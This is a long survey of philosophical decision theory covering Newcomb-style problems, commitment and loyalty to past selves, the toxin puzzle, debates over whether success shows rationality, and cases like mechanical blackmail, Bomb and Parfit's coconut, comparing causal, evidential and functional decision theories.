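CoEU₂(S) = Σᵢ cr(icᵢ) · Σ icᵢ(w : S) · u(w)

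Here cr(icᵢ) is the agent's present confidence that icᵢ was its initial set of beliefs, and u is its present utility function. The formulas can give different results for someone whose values have changed. Under the first, a reformed miser should still act as she would have wished when she was a miser, while the second lets her use her old beliefs to serve her new values. The first is closer to loyalty to a past self, and its result in this case is a reason to doubt that such loyalty is always a virtue.

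Neither formula requires the agent to have made a plan or to have any willpower. This causes trouble for someone with little willpower. Meacham describes an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere of the local bar but believes she will start drinking if she goes. The best strategy is to go and not drink, so cohesive decision theory recommends going. Standard theory takes her likely lapse into account and recommends staying at home.

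Meacham thinks we are justified in accepting a version of the theory to the extent that its prescriptions are intuitively correct. That makes the theory look more like a device for getting the right answers than an account of commitment. He does not claim that agents owe anything to their earlier selves. A norm of loyalty might supply the missing reason for following the theory, but only if it is clear which earlier self the agent should be loyal to.

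### Which beliefs, and at what time

Meacham considers several meanings for "initial". The agent's actual first beliefs seem an arbitrary choice, since there is no obvious reason to prefer them to its latest ones. He finds "ur-priors", the beliefs the agent ought to have if it had no evidence, more attractive. Another possibility is the initial beliefs of an ideal subject in the agent's situation.

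Greene objects that having no evidence is different from being at an earlier time. A hitchhiker without evidence doesn't know whether the driver has already made her forecast. Let p be the probability that she has not. If she is almost never wrong, a strategy of paying gains him p × $1,000,000 and costs him $1,000, so it is worthwhile only if p is above 0.001. If she charged $500,000, p would have to be above 0.5. Whether he should pay would then depend on where the date of the forecast falls among the dates at which he might be living.

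This objection works only against the causal version. On the evidential version, following a strategy of paying is evidence that the driver forecasts payment, whether or not she has already made her forecast, so p drops out of the calculation. Greene can't use this reply, because he rejects evidential expected utility.

He proposes "inceptive maximisation" instead. The agent uses what it now knows about its problem, but follows the plan that would have had the highest causal expected utility at the beginning. "The beginning" could mean the start of the agent's life or the start of everything. The second reading would cover forecasts made before the agent was born.

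To show why the agent should look so far back, Greene describes a case with two psychologists. The first gives the agent $1 billion if she predicts that it will accept a later offer of $1,000. The second gives it $1 million if he predicts that it will refuse. Each is right 90% of the time.

| When the agent compares the plans | Better plan | Advantage over the other plan |
|---|---|---|
| Before both forecasts | Accept the $1,000 | $799,201,000 |
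| Between the forecasts | Refuse it | $799,000 |
| After both forecasts | Accept it | $1,000 |

Looking back to different earlier times therefore gives conflicting advice. Greene chooses the earliest because looking back that far takes every relevant forecast into account, which is a reason based on success. Loyalty to a past self gives no reason to prefer the earliest time, since the agent between the forecasts is as much a past self as the agent before them. If the earliest time is before the agent's birth, there is no past self to be loyal to.

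### An agent with no warning

McClennen's resolute chooser keeps to plans it has actually made. Greene applies this to an agent that first hears of Newcomb's problem when standing in front of the boxes. The agent has no earlier plan to keep to, so it takes both boxes. Cohesive decision theory can prescribe taking one box in the same case, because the agent would have bound itself to do so. McClennen mentions in a footnote that a hypothetical resolution might be enough, but does not develop the idea.

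Hypothetical commitments therefore do better when the agent has had no warning, but the agent has less reason to be loyal to them. Suppose a man would have promised to help his neighbour move house if she had asked in time. She did not ask, so he has broken no promise by staying at home. It may still be good for him to do what he would have promised, but the reason can't be that he gave his word.

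Actual commitments have an advantage when several plans are good enough. Eve has no best strategy, because for any finite number of pieces it would be better to take one more. Meacham handles such cases by permitting any strategy that comes close enough to the limit. But for each piece, some permitted strategy includes taking it, so Eve could act on some permitted strategy at each choice and still take them all. Meacham claims only that his theory permits her to stop, and he notes that theories like McClennen's can require her to stop if she has already decided where.

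Another example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) takes from the philosopher John Broome, is the story of Abraham. God has told him to sacrifice his son Isaac. Suppose that obeying God and saving Isaac serve such different values that neither option is better and they are not equally good. Abraham may then reasonably set out for the mountain and reasonably turn back when he reaches it. But turning back then is worse than never having set out, because he has already damaged his son's trust.

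Abraham's case supports a separate requirement better than the hitchhiker's does. Abraham has no common scale for comparing the outcomes, which expected utility requires, so a commitment could settle what his values leave open. The hitchhiker can compare his options, and his commitment has to override that comparison. But keeping to the plan would require Abraham to kill his son, so consistency should not be the only thing that counts.

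### Reasons to intend and reasons to drink

The toxin puzzle isolates the question of whether an intention formed for its own rewards gives someone a reason to act. In the original version, from Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983), a brain scanner checks at midnight whether you intend to drink the toxin, and you would drink it the following afternoon, hours after receiving the million. The contract forbids you to hire a hypnotist to implant the intention, or a hitman to kill you if you do not drink. You also cannot treat drinking as evidence that you will be paid, as you might in Newcomb's problem, because either nobody has had the offer before or past winners drank less often than past losers.

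According to Kavka, the million is so hard to win because intentions are dispositions to act that are based on reasons for acting. Those reasons limit what we can intend, just as our evidence limits what we can believe. The million is a reason to intend to drink but not a reason to drink, so it does not help you form the intention.

Others reply that drinking is rational, so you can intend to do it. *On the Rationalist Solution to Kavka's Toxin Puzzle* (2009) calls this arguably the most popular approach among philosophers, but argues that it fails. Spohn defends drinking within CDT, using the reflexive models he also applies to Newcomb's problem. Wapner (2024), in *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, uses a mathematical model to find the best course of action, then rejects the result as irrational.

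Kavka mentions in passing that an unusual kind of person, too proud ever to let herself off a promise she has made to herself, could form the intention by making one. Such a person is loyal to her past self and can easily win the million without any tricks. But if her pride matters more to her than a day's illness, drinking also has the higher expected utility, so her loyalty is one of her preferences and CDT already takes it into account. A separate requirement would have to give a reason to drink to someone who takes no such pride. That person can release herself from the promise whenever she likes, and she will want to by the afternoon.

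### Keeping a resolution

Chrisoula Andreou, in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* (2022), notes that commitment can seem redundant if you prefer the option you are committed to and irrational if you don't. She surveys two main defences of resoluteness. One is that it can be rational not to reconsider a settled plan, as in Verbeek's example of Ulysses on his way past the bar. The other, which Gauthier took, is that it can be rational to follow a beneficial way of deliberating even when it leads to an act you do not prefer. If either defence works, paying for a device to bind yourself may be unnecessary. That would matter to procrastinators, who may also put off looking for such a device.

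Andreou also questions the contrast between judging acts and judging ways of deliberating. What someone is doing at a given moment usually extends beyond it, and we can judge it as a whole or as it unfolds. She suggests that if we judge acts and ways of deliberating in the same way, our verdicts on them will match. Judged as a whole, forming the intention and then drinking the toxin is excellent. Judged from the afternoon onwards, drinking is a bad idea, and so is continuing to deliberate in a way that recommends it. On this account, a causal theorist who praises the disposition but condemns the act is judging the disposition as a whole and the act only in part. The theorist can answer that in the afternoon only the remaining part is still up to her.

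Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, compare a decision to a golf swing, which has to include a follow-through after the ball is in flight. They argue that a rational person's intentions and choices are coherent over time, and that this coherence links the choice of one box to the forecast through a common cause. The comparison explains why an agent who intends to take both boxes at the last moment already differs from a committed one-boxer. However, a golfer who swung properly and somehow stopped just after impact would not spoil the shot, and a two-boxer will say that she is in the same position once the boxes are closed.

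Arntzenius and colleagues give intentions a more modest role. In their example, Fred has to say "0" or "1" infinitely many times, and wins a prize if he says "1" infinitely often. No single answer affects whether he wins, so he is indifferent each time. If he could have formed an intention at the start that made him likely to keep saying "1", he was irrational not to. This requires nothing beyond ordinary decision theory, because Fred never has a reason to abandon his intention. The toxin drinker does have a reason to abandon hers, so her intention would have to count against that reason.

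### One commitment to cover everything

A 2026 proposal called "commitment theory" tries to combine the advantages of actual and hypothetical commitments. Everyone agrees that it is worth binding yourself in advance to refuse a blackmailer who threatens only people he expects to pay. Commitment theory says you should commit now, rather than case by case, to doing whatever it would have been good to have committed to. The commitment is actual, but its content is hypothetical, so it covers problems you have never thought about and would already bind you if you met Newcomb's problem without warning.

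Under this proposal, causal theorists may be right that the acts it requires are irrational. A hitchhiker who has made the general commitment can agree that paying gains him nothing, and pay because he won't betray his past self, without claiming that his choice affects the past. He is still supposed to act as an FDT agent would, even where keeping the commitment means burning to death. Whether people could keep such a commitment is an empirical question. People do sometimes get up early because they decided to the night before, but much less is at stake in that case.

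The proposal presents the general commitment as good by definition, which is not quite true for a causal agent. Such an agent, like Soares and Fallenstein's self-rewriting agent, would want an exception for forecasts based on what it was like before committing. According to the proposal, the exception doesn't matter because practically nobody has predicted us closely enough before we make the commitment. That may be true of people, but it depends on their circumstances, so it doesn't make the commitment good by definition. The commitment also leaves open how to work out what would have happened if one had committed to something else, so the dispute between causal and evidential reasoning remains.

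The philosopher who proposed commitment theory does not prefer it himself. He thinks anyone who tries to justify such a commitment will eventually face the metaphysical questions the theory was meant to avoid, such as whether an agent is identical to its algorithm and whether unrealised possibilities matter. He believes updateless theorists are closer to the truth, and offers commitment theory as a way for the two sides to agree on smaller claims first. Updateless theorists may still find the concession too large, since they want an account of rationality on which one should always do what is rational.

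Even if loyalty is a separate requirement, the hitchhiker still needs to know whether loyalty or expected utility takes priority when they conflict. If expected utility does, he keeps the money, and a driver who foresees this leaves him in the desert. If loyalty does, he needs a reason to put it first. If the reason is that loyalty benefits him, MacIntosh can object that he has already received the benefit. If the reason is that he cares about loyalty for its own sake, he is maximising expected utility in the ordinary way, like Kavka's proud promise-keeper.

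If commitment is a separate requirement, it must bind the hitchhiker whether or not he benefits or cares. Promises to other people seem to bind in this way, but breaking them usually lets somebody down. If the hitchhiker keeps the money, it is harder to see whom he lets down apart from the driver. His past self wanted above all to get out of the desert, and he already has what he wanted.

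## Whether getting richer shows that a theory is rational

Defenders of all four views can accept that people who take one box in Newcomb's problem usually leave with a million dollars, while those who take both usually leave with a thousand. They disagree about whether this counts in favour of a theory that recommends taking one box.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), described how one-boxers taunt two-boxers by asking why, if they are so smart, they aren't rich. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, sets the taunt out as an argument, adapted from Arif Ahmed and Huw Price:

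1. In Newcomb problems, one-boxing returns more on average than two-boxing.
2. Everyone can see that this is so.
3. One-boxing therefore foreseeably does better than two-boxing.
4. CDT therefore commits anyone facing the problem to the foreseeably worse option.

Ahmed and Price conclude that it is rational to take one box, but two-boxers can accept all four steps of their argument and still reject that conclusion. Lewis argued that "the riches were reserved for the irrational" and that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, because there was no million to be had by the time they chose.

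Lewis then asked whether one-boxers must at least admit that a predictor could reward irrationality, whatever rationality turns out to be, and concluded with regret that they need not. Suppose a predictor announces that he will leave a million only for people who make the choice that is irrational according to EDT. If that choice were taking one box, then taking one box would be excellent evidence of a million, and so would be rational according to EDT. The same contradiction follows if the choice is taking both. Such a predictor is impossible unless he takes people by surprise. Lewis called the result a standoff, because one-boxers can consistently deny that riches ever foreseeably go to the irrational, while two-boxers can consistently deny that the riches prove anything.

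Yudkowsky and Soares agree that some problems reward bad theories. They imagine "alphabetical decision theory", which picks the act that comes first alphabetically and does very well if a predictor rewards only its followers. But we already know that this theory gives bad advice elsewhere, and they think EDT does too, because of the harmless-smoking case. FDT recommends both smoking and taking one box, so it has no such record of bad advice. Dismissing its winnings as a reward for irrationality would assume that one-boxing is irrational, which is the point in dispute.

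Evidential theorists are in a poor position to use the argument, because in some cases evidential agents end up poorer than causal agents. Schwarz, in *Why ain'cha rich?*, a blog post with the same title as Lewis's paper, takes an example from Frank Arntzenius. The Yankees beat the Red Sox 90% of the time. A bet on the Yankees gains $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox gains $2 or loses $1. Before you choose, a perfect predictor tells you whether your bet will win. If it will win, you would rather gain $2 than $1, and if it will lose, you would rather lose $1 than $2. An evidential agent therefore always bets on the Red Sox and loses 70 cents a game on average, while a causal agent bets on the Yankees and gains 70 cents.

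Ahmed answers that only what the agent can foresee from its evidence at the time should count, and an agent who knows that its bet will win can foresee a better return from betting on the Red Sox. Schwarz objects that this amounts to judging theories by whether they conform to EDT.

Weatherson has a more elaborate case. A player sees how a fair coin has landed and then says "Up" or "Down". A demon who has reliably predicted the player's strategy, but cannot see the coin, hears this and guesses how the coin landed. The player's payoffs are:

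| Coin and call | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, "Up" | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, "Down" | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, "Up" | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, "Down" | 0 | 44 |

Everyone should say "Up" after heads. After tails, an evidential agent says "Down", which makes it almost certain that it will get 44. But the demon can then tell from the call how the coin landed, so the agent gets 40 after heads and 44 after tails, an average of 42. A version of CDT developed by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow recommends "Up" after tails as well. The demon then learns nothing from the call and guesses at random, so the average is (40 + 400 + 40 + 28)/4 = 127.

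If the 400 were less than 60, the evidential agent would do better, although agents following either theory ignore that figure when they choose after tails. Weatherson infers that the argument is about which theory it would have been best to adopt at the start, and that evidential theorists therefore cannot coherently use it. He leaves open whether supporters of theories like FDT can. An agent that ranks policies in advance considers the 400, and would change its call after tails if the figure fell below 60. The argument therefore suits updateless theorists better than evidential ones.

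### Three arguments for leaving the $1,000

Yudkowsky and Soares give three arguments for leaving the visible $1,000 when both boxes are transparent. The first, from precommitment, is that other agents would commit in advance to leaving it. The second, from the value of information, is that an evidential agent would pay for a blindfold. The third is that followers of FDT get more utility.

They say that the argument from utility gives the arguments from precommitment and information "their teeth". They would probably endorse binding oneself in advance or avoiding information if that were important for getting more utility. Those two arguments therefore add little for someone who doubts that success is the right test.

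To support the argument from utility, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine hearing that a beloved daughter follows FDT. They think this would be good news, because she will get more of what she wants. They also think it would be strange if parents had to hide textbooks on the correct theory of rationality for fear that their children would believe them. But a causal theorist can be just as glad without accepting FDT, and how glad a parent should be depends on which predictors the daughter will meet.

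### What counts as a fair problem

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no theory does best everywhere. They claim only that FDT appears to do at least as well as its rivals in fair problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in the problem at hand. They count Newcomb's problem as fair because the predictor doesn't care how or why someone takes one box. If she scanned agents' brains and punished those who followed CDT, the problem would be unfair.

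Yudkowsky and Soares also admit that they cannot yet define fairness precisely. Suppose a game punishes anyone who makes the same choice as a copy of Fiona, their example of an FDT agent. Fiona always loses, while Carl, who follows CDT, might win. The rule depends only on what players do, but it seems rigged against Fiona. Yudkowsky and Soares would rather compare her score with Carl's score in a version that uses a copy of Carl instead. However, they know of no general way to turn a problem that is unfair to one theory into an equivalent problem for another, so critics can suspect them of excusing FDT's losses case by case.

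The definition also relies on the word "depends", as Schwarz points out in *On Functional Decision Theory*. A causal theorist will say that the payoff in Newcomb's problem depends partly on what is already in box B, which the agent can't control, so the problem is unfair. If dependence is a matter of evidence, EDT will often outperform FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares need a notion of dependence on which the forecast depends on the agent's decision but a gene does not, and that notion is already part of their theory.

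### Newcomb's Revenge

Schwarz proposes a case in which one-boxers do worse. The boxes look the same as in the original Newcomb's problem, but a demon has predicted what the agent would do in that problem. She puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she thinks the agent would take both boxes there, and leaves it empty if she thinks the agent would take one. Everyone should take both boxes in the new problem. If they do and the demon is right, people who would one-box in the original get $1,000, and people who would two-box get $1,001,000.

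By Yudkowsky and Soares's definition this problem is unfair, because the payoff depends on what the agent would do in a different problem. They had already set aside an almost identical case, in which a mind reader pays people who would two-box, for this reason. Schwarz thinks the two problems are equally fair, since each demon favours agents with a certain disposition. But in the original problem, the demon forecasts the same choice that the agent is making. That difference matters only if the forecast depends on the choice in the relevant sense, which a causal theorist denies.

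An agent might still face the Revenge even if the case is excluded from a contest between theories. With a 99% accurate demon, a disposition to one-box gains $979,000 on average in each original problem and loses $980,000 in each Revenge, so it is worth having only if the original is at least slightly more common. An updateless agent that chooses a single policy for every problem it might face would therefore two-box in Newcomb's problem if it thought the Revenge more likely.

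### Procreation

In another of Schwarz's cases, from *On Functional Decision Theory*, a man is deciding whether to have children and is certain that having them would make him miserable. He also has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he might well not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. FDT therefore tells him to have children. A man who follows CDT stays childless and has a much better life.

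Whether this problem is fair depends on which theory we assume the father follows. If he follows FDT whatever theory his son follows, a son who follows CDT exists because of what FDT recommends, not because of how he decides. The problem is then unfair in the same way as the game against Fiona's copy. If each father shares his son's theory, the problem seems fair by Yudkowsky and Soares's notion of dependence, because the same decision function determines both choices. Fewer sons who follow CDT are then born, but those who are born live better. FDT does better only if we count never having been born as a loss.

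A commenter on Schwarz's review argues that the story can't happen if fathers and sons always decide alike. Each father would need a father of his own with the same reason to have children, but the first man in the line would have had no such reason. Schwarz replies that he meant that the father's choice was only likely to match the son's. That avoids the contradiction but leaves open whether an average should include people who were never born.

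### Who is being compared with whom

With transparent boxes and a 99% accurate predictor, which kind of agent does better depends on when the comparison begins:

| Comparison | Leaves the $1,000 if B is full, takes both if it is empty | Always takes both |
|---|---|---|
| Agents facing two full boxes | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Agents facing an empty box B | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Average, followed from before the prediction | $990,010 | $11,000 |

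Taking both boxes is at least as good as taking one, whatever the agent sees. But agents who always take both do far worse on average than agents who take one, because the two groups usually see different things.

Schwarz thinks comparing agents' outcomes is informative only if the agents face the same choice. He imagines a dinner where people with a record of endorsing CDT choose from an excellent menu, while evidential theorists choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The causal theorists eat better, but that is no reason to accept CDT. A defender of FDT can answer that the host responds to the guests' past opinions, whereas the predictor responds to what the agent will do with the boxes. That answer again assumes that the prediction depends on the choice.

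People disagree about when two choices are the same. Schwarz holds fixed everything relevant that is outside the agent's control, including the contents of the boxes. Ahmed holds fixed what the agent knows when it chooses. Defenders of FDT describe the problem in a way that leaves out what the agent happens to see. The richer agents are then:

| What makes two choices the same | Opaque box B | Transparent box B |
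|---|---|---|
| The same contents in the boxes | Two-boxers | Two-boxers |
| The same information | One-boxers | Two-boxers |
| The same set-up, whatever the agent sees | One-boxers | One-boxers |

The rows match the advice of CDT, EDT and FDT in that order, so each theory wins by the comparison its defenders prefer. *Riches and Rationality* defends the causal comparison by arguing that the sign of rationality is the wealth agents create in the long run, not the wealth they end up with. On a causal reading, a two-boxer creates $1,000 each time, and a one-boxer, who leaves the $1,000 behind, creates nothing. A functional theorist would credit the one-boxer with creating the million.

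### Theories that put success first

Greene argues that we should test decision theories as a pharmacologist tests drugs, by varying one thing and observing the result. If we vary the act and hold the forecast fixed, taking both boxes earns $1,000 more than taking one. If we instead vary the theory an agent holds, starting before the forecast is made, agents whose theories recommend one box do much better. Both experiments measure causal effects, so on Greene's view a one-boxer need not accept the evidential definition of expected utility. This also explains why smoking is rational in the harmless-smoking case, since neither the act nor the theory affects the inborn condition.

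He takes the general idea from Thomas Schelling's work on coordination. Two people in separate rooms win a prize if both say "heads" or both say "tails". The only advice they can get from standard game theory is to pick at random, which works half the time, but most people say "heads" and do better. Schelling concluded that the most successful rule is a rational one, however we come to justify it.

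Greene counts only tests in which agents have accurate beliefs and unlimited powers of calculation, and in which the rewards do not essentially refer to the agent's theory. A demon who kills followers of CDT is no evidence against CDT, just as a flu drug may still work if somebody poisons everyone who takes it. This restriction on rewards is weaker than Yudkowsky and Soares's, and Newcomb's Revenge satisfies it because the demon rewards a predicted act, not a theory. Greene suspects that no theory is best in every suitable test. He also excludes predictions made before an agent's birth, since the agent's theory could not have influenced them. By that standard, the man in Procreation should stay childless.

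The comparison with drug trials clarifies the disagreement, but we cannot settle what to vary by running an experiment. Greene varies theories because he finds it odd that being rational should leave people worse off, and a causal theorist who finds this acceptable has no reason to do the same.

Verbeek, in *Justifying Rational Choice*, observes that Gauthier and McClennen treat success as necessary for a theory to be rational when they reject orthodox theories for doing badly, and as sufficient when they defend their own for doing better. He rejects both conditions. A person who cares only about money and is neutral about risk should pay $1 for a 10% chance of $100, though she will probably get nothing, so success isn't necessary. Nor is it sufficient, since someone who wins a lottery at terrible odds still chose badly.

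Expected success would deal with those examples, but Verbeek has further doubts. David Velleman argued that choosing a procedure because it succeeds is itself a practical choice, so it presupposes some procedure for making such choices. Verbeek thinks this is circular only if accepting a procedure means believing something about it, since a pragmatist may accept whatever works. But he is convinced by the comparison with belief, where a good method of inquiry aims at truth and sometimes misses it, and a bad method can produce true beliefs by luck.

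Judging an agent by its success also requires a best outcome to compare against. Suppose an agent prefers A when A, B and C are available, but prefers C to A once B is gone. We can't simply praise a resolute chooser for reaching A, because it is unclear that A is best.

Verbeek requires a justified belief that the procedure will succeed. An updateless agent in front of two full boxes can justifiably believe that its policy was the most profitable one beforehand, but not that leaving the $1,000 will now make it richer than taking it, unless it counts the possibility that box B is empty.

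### A policy-maker's measure

In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) complains that people often say one theory outperforms another without defining performance. He proposes measuring it by E(U(d)), where U(d) is the utility a person would get if a policy-maker made everyone follow decision theory d, perhaps through education, and E is the average over the population.

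Under certain assumptions, what Sjölander calls personal decision theory does best by this measure. It tells each agent to choose the act that would bring that agent the most utility, whereas CDT, as he defines it, tells everyone to choose the act with the best average effect. Suppose 60% of people would be better off smoking and 40% would be better off not smoking, and that for each person the better act is worth 1 and the worse act is worth 0. If everyone followed CDT in this sense, they would all smoke and average 0.6, compared with an average of 1 if everyone followed personal decision theory.

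His proof assumes that agents have correct models of whatever their theory tells them to maximise, and that the theory affects utility only through the acts it recommends. Under the first assumption, agents following personal decision theory know exactly what utility each act would bring them, so unsurprisingly the theory does best. The second assumption fails in Newcomb's problem if the agent's theory influences the forecast, and therefore whether the box contains the million.

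In Newcomb's problem, personal decision theory and CDT both recommend two boxes. Let Δ be how much more likely the predictor is to forecast two-boxing if the policy-maker imposes CDT instead of EDT. With x for the small sum and z for the large one, CDT does better when

Δ < x/z

With prizes of $1,000 and $1,000,000, EDT does better than CDT when Δ exceeds 0.001. If the predictor relies only on age, sex and education, imposing a different theory will not change her forecasts, so Δ is zero and CDT does better by $1,000. If she can read signs of how people decide, such as their eye movements, Δ might be close to 1. Sjölander assumes that the predictor treats theories alike if they recommend the same act to everyone, so FDT would score the same as EDT here.

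Teaching people to one-box is worthwhile only if the predictor's forecasts change when people adopt a different decision theory. A predictor can be very accurate in an ordinary population without meeting this condition.

### Whether any measure is neutral

Sjölander's measure applies equally to every theory, but it reflects the position of someone who chooses a theory for other people, possibly before the predictor has examined them. Causal theorists can accept its results and still deny that a person facing the boxes must choose as that policy-maker would wish. Sjölander himself says the right measure depends on the perspective one adopts.

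Schwarz concludes that "why ain'cha rich?" arguments always beg the question, and admits he has no neutral defence of his own way of comparing agents. Isaacs and Levinstein similarly hold that any sensible theory is optimal by its own standard. They think the best way to argue against a theory is to make its standard look foolish, and try to do this to EDT.

In their example, captors toss a coin and will torture a prisoner if it lands tails. A lamp then flashes in each of two rounds, and a red flash is evidence of tails. When the prisoner sees red, he can pay $1 to make the lamp flash red in any later round, whatever the coin showed. The captors erase his memory between rounds, so he doesn't know which round he is in, but he is sure he will decide the same way whenever he sees red. Under EDT he pays, because if he is someone who pays, the red flash he has just seen is weaker evidence of torture.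 Prisoners who pay are tortured exactly as often as those who don't, and they are poorer. Under CDT and FDT, he keeps his money.

Here the outcomes do count against a theory without assuming that a rival theory is correct, because paying changes only the prisoner's evidence, not his chance of torture. CDT and FDT lack this common ground in the transparent-box case because they disagree about whether the million depends on the choice.

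## Whether to keep to a policy when it is sure to cost you

An agent that leaves $1,000 beside a full box still gets a million dollars, so it loses little by keeping to its policy. But in other cases, the policy that is best ex ante can lead an agent to a point where keeping to it means ruin or death and brings nothing in return. Someone who adopted the policy only as a device for winning would drop it at that point, but Yudkowsky and Soares think the agent should keep to it.

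### A blackmailer's mistake

In a case that Yudkowsky and Soares call mechanical blackmail, a blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and the agent. She has written a program that, once started, can't be stopped and will publish the information unless the agent sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. Publication would cost each of them $1,000,000, so she starts the program only if she predicts that the agent will pay. Causal and evidential agents pay when they receive her demand, because losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. She can foresee this, so she blackmails them.

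An FDT agent refuses. If the blackmailer never makes mistakes, refusing costs nothing, because she never writes to a refuser. Now suppose there is a probability e that she wrongly expects a refuser to pay. The average losses are:

- Policy of paying: $1,000, since she always blackmails payers
- Policy of refusing: e × $1,000,000

Refusing is the better policy as long as the error rate e is below 0.1%. At 0.09%, the rate Yudkowsky and Soares use, a refuser loses $900 on average. They also print 0.011% as a rate at which the agent should pay, but refusing would then cost only $110 on average. Their argument needs a rate of 0.11%, where refusing costs $1,100.

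At an error rate of 0.09%, about one refuser in 1,100 gets a letter. That agent knows the blackmailer has made a mistake and that refusing will cost it $999,000 more than paying. Yudkowsky and Soares say it should refuse anyway, because "it's advantageous to be the kind of agent that makes such decisions". They add that it would not want to switch to CDT even temporarily, until the deadline passed, because it imagines that FDT agents who did so would receive more letters.

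Schwarz's proud man could refuse because he would rather be ruined than submit, but this agent cares only about money. It also cannot plan to refuse in general and pay only when the blackmailer makes a mistake. Every letter to a refuser is a mistake, so an agent with that plan would pay whenever a letter came, and the blackmailer would treat it as a payer.

### A bomb in plain view

In Bomb, a case from MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, keeping to the policy means dying. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and taking it means burning slowly to death. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. A predictor, now long dead, forecast the choice by simulating the agent, and put a bomb in Left only if she forecast Right. She left a note saying that she forecast Right. Her forecasts are wrong once in a trillion trillion cases. The agent is the last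 person in the universe and will never face another predictor.

CDT and EDT both recommend taking Right and paying the $100. FDT recommends taking Left, where the bomb is. Let D be the amount of money whose loss would be as bad for the agent as burning to death. Judged in advance, a policy of taking Right on seeing the bomb costs about $100, while a policy of taking Left costs an average of 10⁻²⁴ × D. Left is therefore the better policy unless D is more than $10²⁶. If D is $10 million, the Left policy costs an average of 10⁻¹⁷ dollars.

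An agent who thinks burning to death is worse than losing any sum of money would choose Right even when ranking policies. Those preferences violate the continuity axiom, though. Few people act on them, since most of us accept small risks of death to save a little money or time.

A commenter on MacAskill's critique points out that he does not specify what the simulated agent sees. If it sees no bomb, the forecast depends only on what the agent would do with an empty Left box. The best policy is then to take Left if it is empty and Right if the bomb is in Left, so an updateless agent pays the $100 when it sees the bomb, like anyone else.

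The theories therefore disagree only if the simulation sees a bomb too. But then an agent that sees a bomb can't tell whether it is itself real or simulated. If it is disposed to take Left, its simulation always sees a bomb, while the real agent sees one only when the predictor errs, so the agent is almost certainly the simulation. In this version, taking Left carries only a tiny risk of death and will almost certainly save the agent's real counterpart $100.

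The commenter adds that a selfish agent might still prefer Right. If it is the simulation, it gains nothing for itself by taking Left, and if it is real, Left will kill it. Updateless decision theory can't accommodate this kind of selfishness, because its utility function ranks whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is "me".

The test is cleaner if the predictor forecasts without simulating anyone. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (Schmied, 2026) retells Bomb this way. The predictor has forecast, by whatever method, what the agent would do on seeing the bomb, and the box on the right holds a glitter bomb that will take hours to clean up. The narrator has resolved always to do whatever it would have been good to commit to. The narrator works out the odds, weeps, reaches for the glitter bomb, stops inches away, and finally takes the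 real bomb instead, out of loyalty to a past self.

The story makes the choice easier to imagine but makes it harder to say what kind of reason the narrator has. The narrator expects to feel self-hatred after taking the glitter bomb. If that would be worse than burning to death, the narrator is acting on an ordinary preference, like Kavka's proud promise-keeper. Otherwise, the story explains why someone might be unable to take the safer box but gives them no reason to refuse it.

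### Guaranteed Payoffs

MacAskill's objection rests on a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent that is certain which state of the world it is in and how much utility each act will bring should choose the act that brings the most. He expects some Bayesians to object that nobody should be completely certain of an empirical fact, and replies that a similar principle for near-certainty would work just as well.

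Defenders of FDT reply that the principle also rules out useful cooperation between an agent's possible selves. Suppose a good predictor offers a bet on a fair coin, in which the agent wins $2 or loses $1. Nobody can enforce the bet, and the predictor will pay only if he thinks the agent would have paid after losing. Before the toss, being ready to pay has an expected value of 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50. But once the agent has lost, it knows that paying will cost it $1 and gain it nothing. Guaranteed Payoffs requires it to keep the dollar, so an agent that follows the principle can never collect the $2.

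The hitchhiker who has reached the city is in the same position. Anyone who thinks that self-interest requires him to pay the driver has already rejected Guaranteed Payoffs, so an appeal to the principle can't persuade them. Causal theorists never accepted that self-interest requires him to pay, so they can adopt the principle without giving up any of their views.

Demski argues that anyone who states a decision problem should have in mind some way of predictably putting agents into it. Bomb includes the predictor's error rate, which implies that agents disposed to take Left will almost never see a bomb. He thinks we should judge a policy by how it does across all the outcomes the set-up makes possible. He compares the agent who faces the bomb to a gambler who accepted excellent odds and lost, and another defender of FDT compares the agent to a passenger whose plane crashed. The gambler and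 the passenger made sensible choices that turned out badly.

However, the gambler and the passenger made their choices before anything went wrong. The agent in Bomb can see the bomb and can still pay $100 to avoid it. If it keeps to its policy, it is more like a passenger who sees that an engine is on fire and boards anyway because he decided yesterday that flying was safe. Demski can say that the agent's policy was optimal, but he needs a further argument that the agent should still follow it after seeing the bomb.

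Another of MacAskill's objections to judging choices by a prior is less successful. Suppose you expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but then tasted both and preferred hummus. He thinks maximising expected utility by your prior would mean choosing avocado. Demski replies that the best policy, even by that prior, is to choose whichever you turn out to prefer. No predictor is involved, so ranking policies and updating give the same answer, as in other ordinary cases.

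### Dying over a coconut

Gauthier faced the same difficulty with threats. In Parfit's coconut case, an islander and his companion can read each other's characters. The companion has a bomb and, hoping to enslave the islander, has become someone who always carries out his threats. The islander learned to ignore threats because it was the only way to stay free. This should have made it pointless to threaten him, but in a momentary lapse the companion demands a coconut and threatens to blow them both up.

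In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier held that it is rational to act on a disposition if you acquired it because you reasonably believed it would make your life go better. The islander had good reason to become a threat-ignorer, and Gauthier at first accepted that he should therefore keep the coconut and die. He later required that you still have reason to believe acquiring the disposition made your life go better. The fatal threat shows the islander that it did not, so he may hand over the coconut.

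Parfit then supposes that the islander would have died some time ago if he had not learned to ignore threats. Acquiring the disposition did make his life go better, so on Gauthier's revised view he should again let himself be killed. Parfit sees no reason to keep acting on a disposition that has become disastrous merely because it was once useful.

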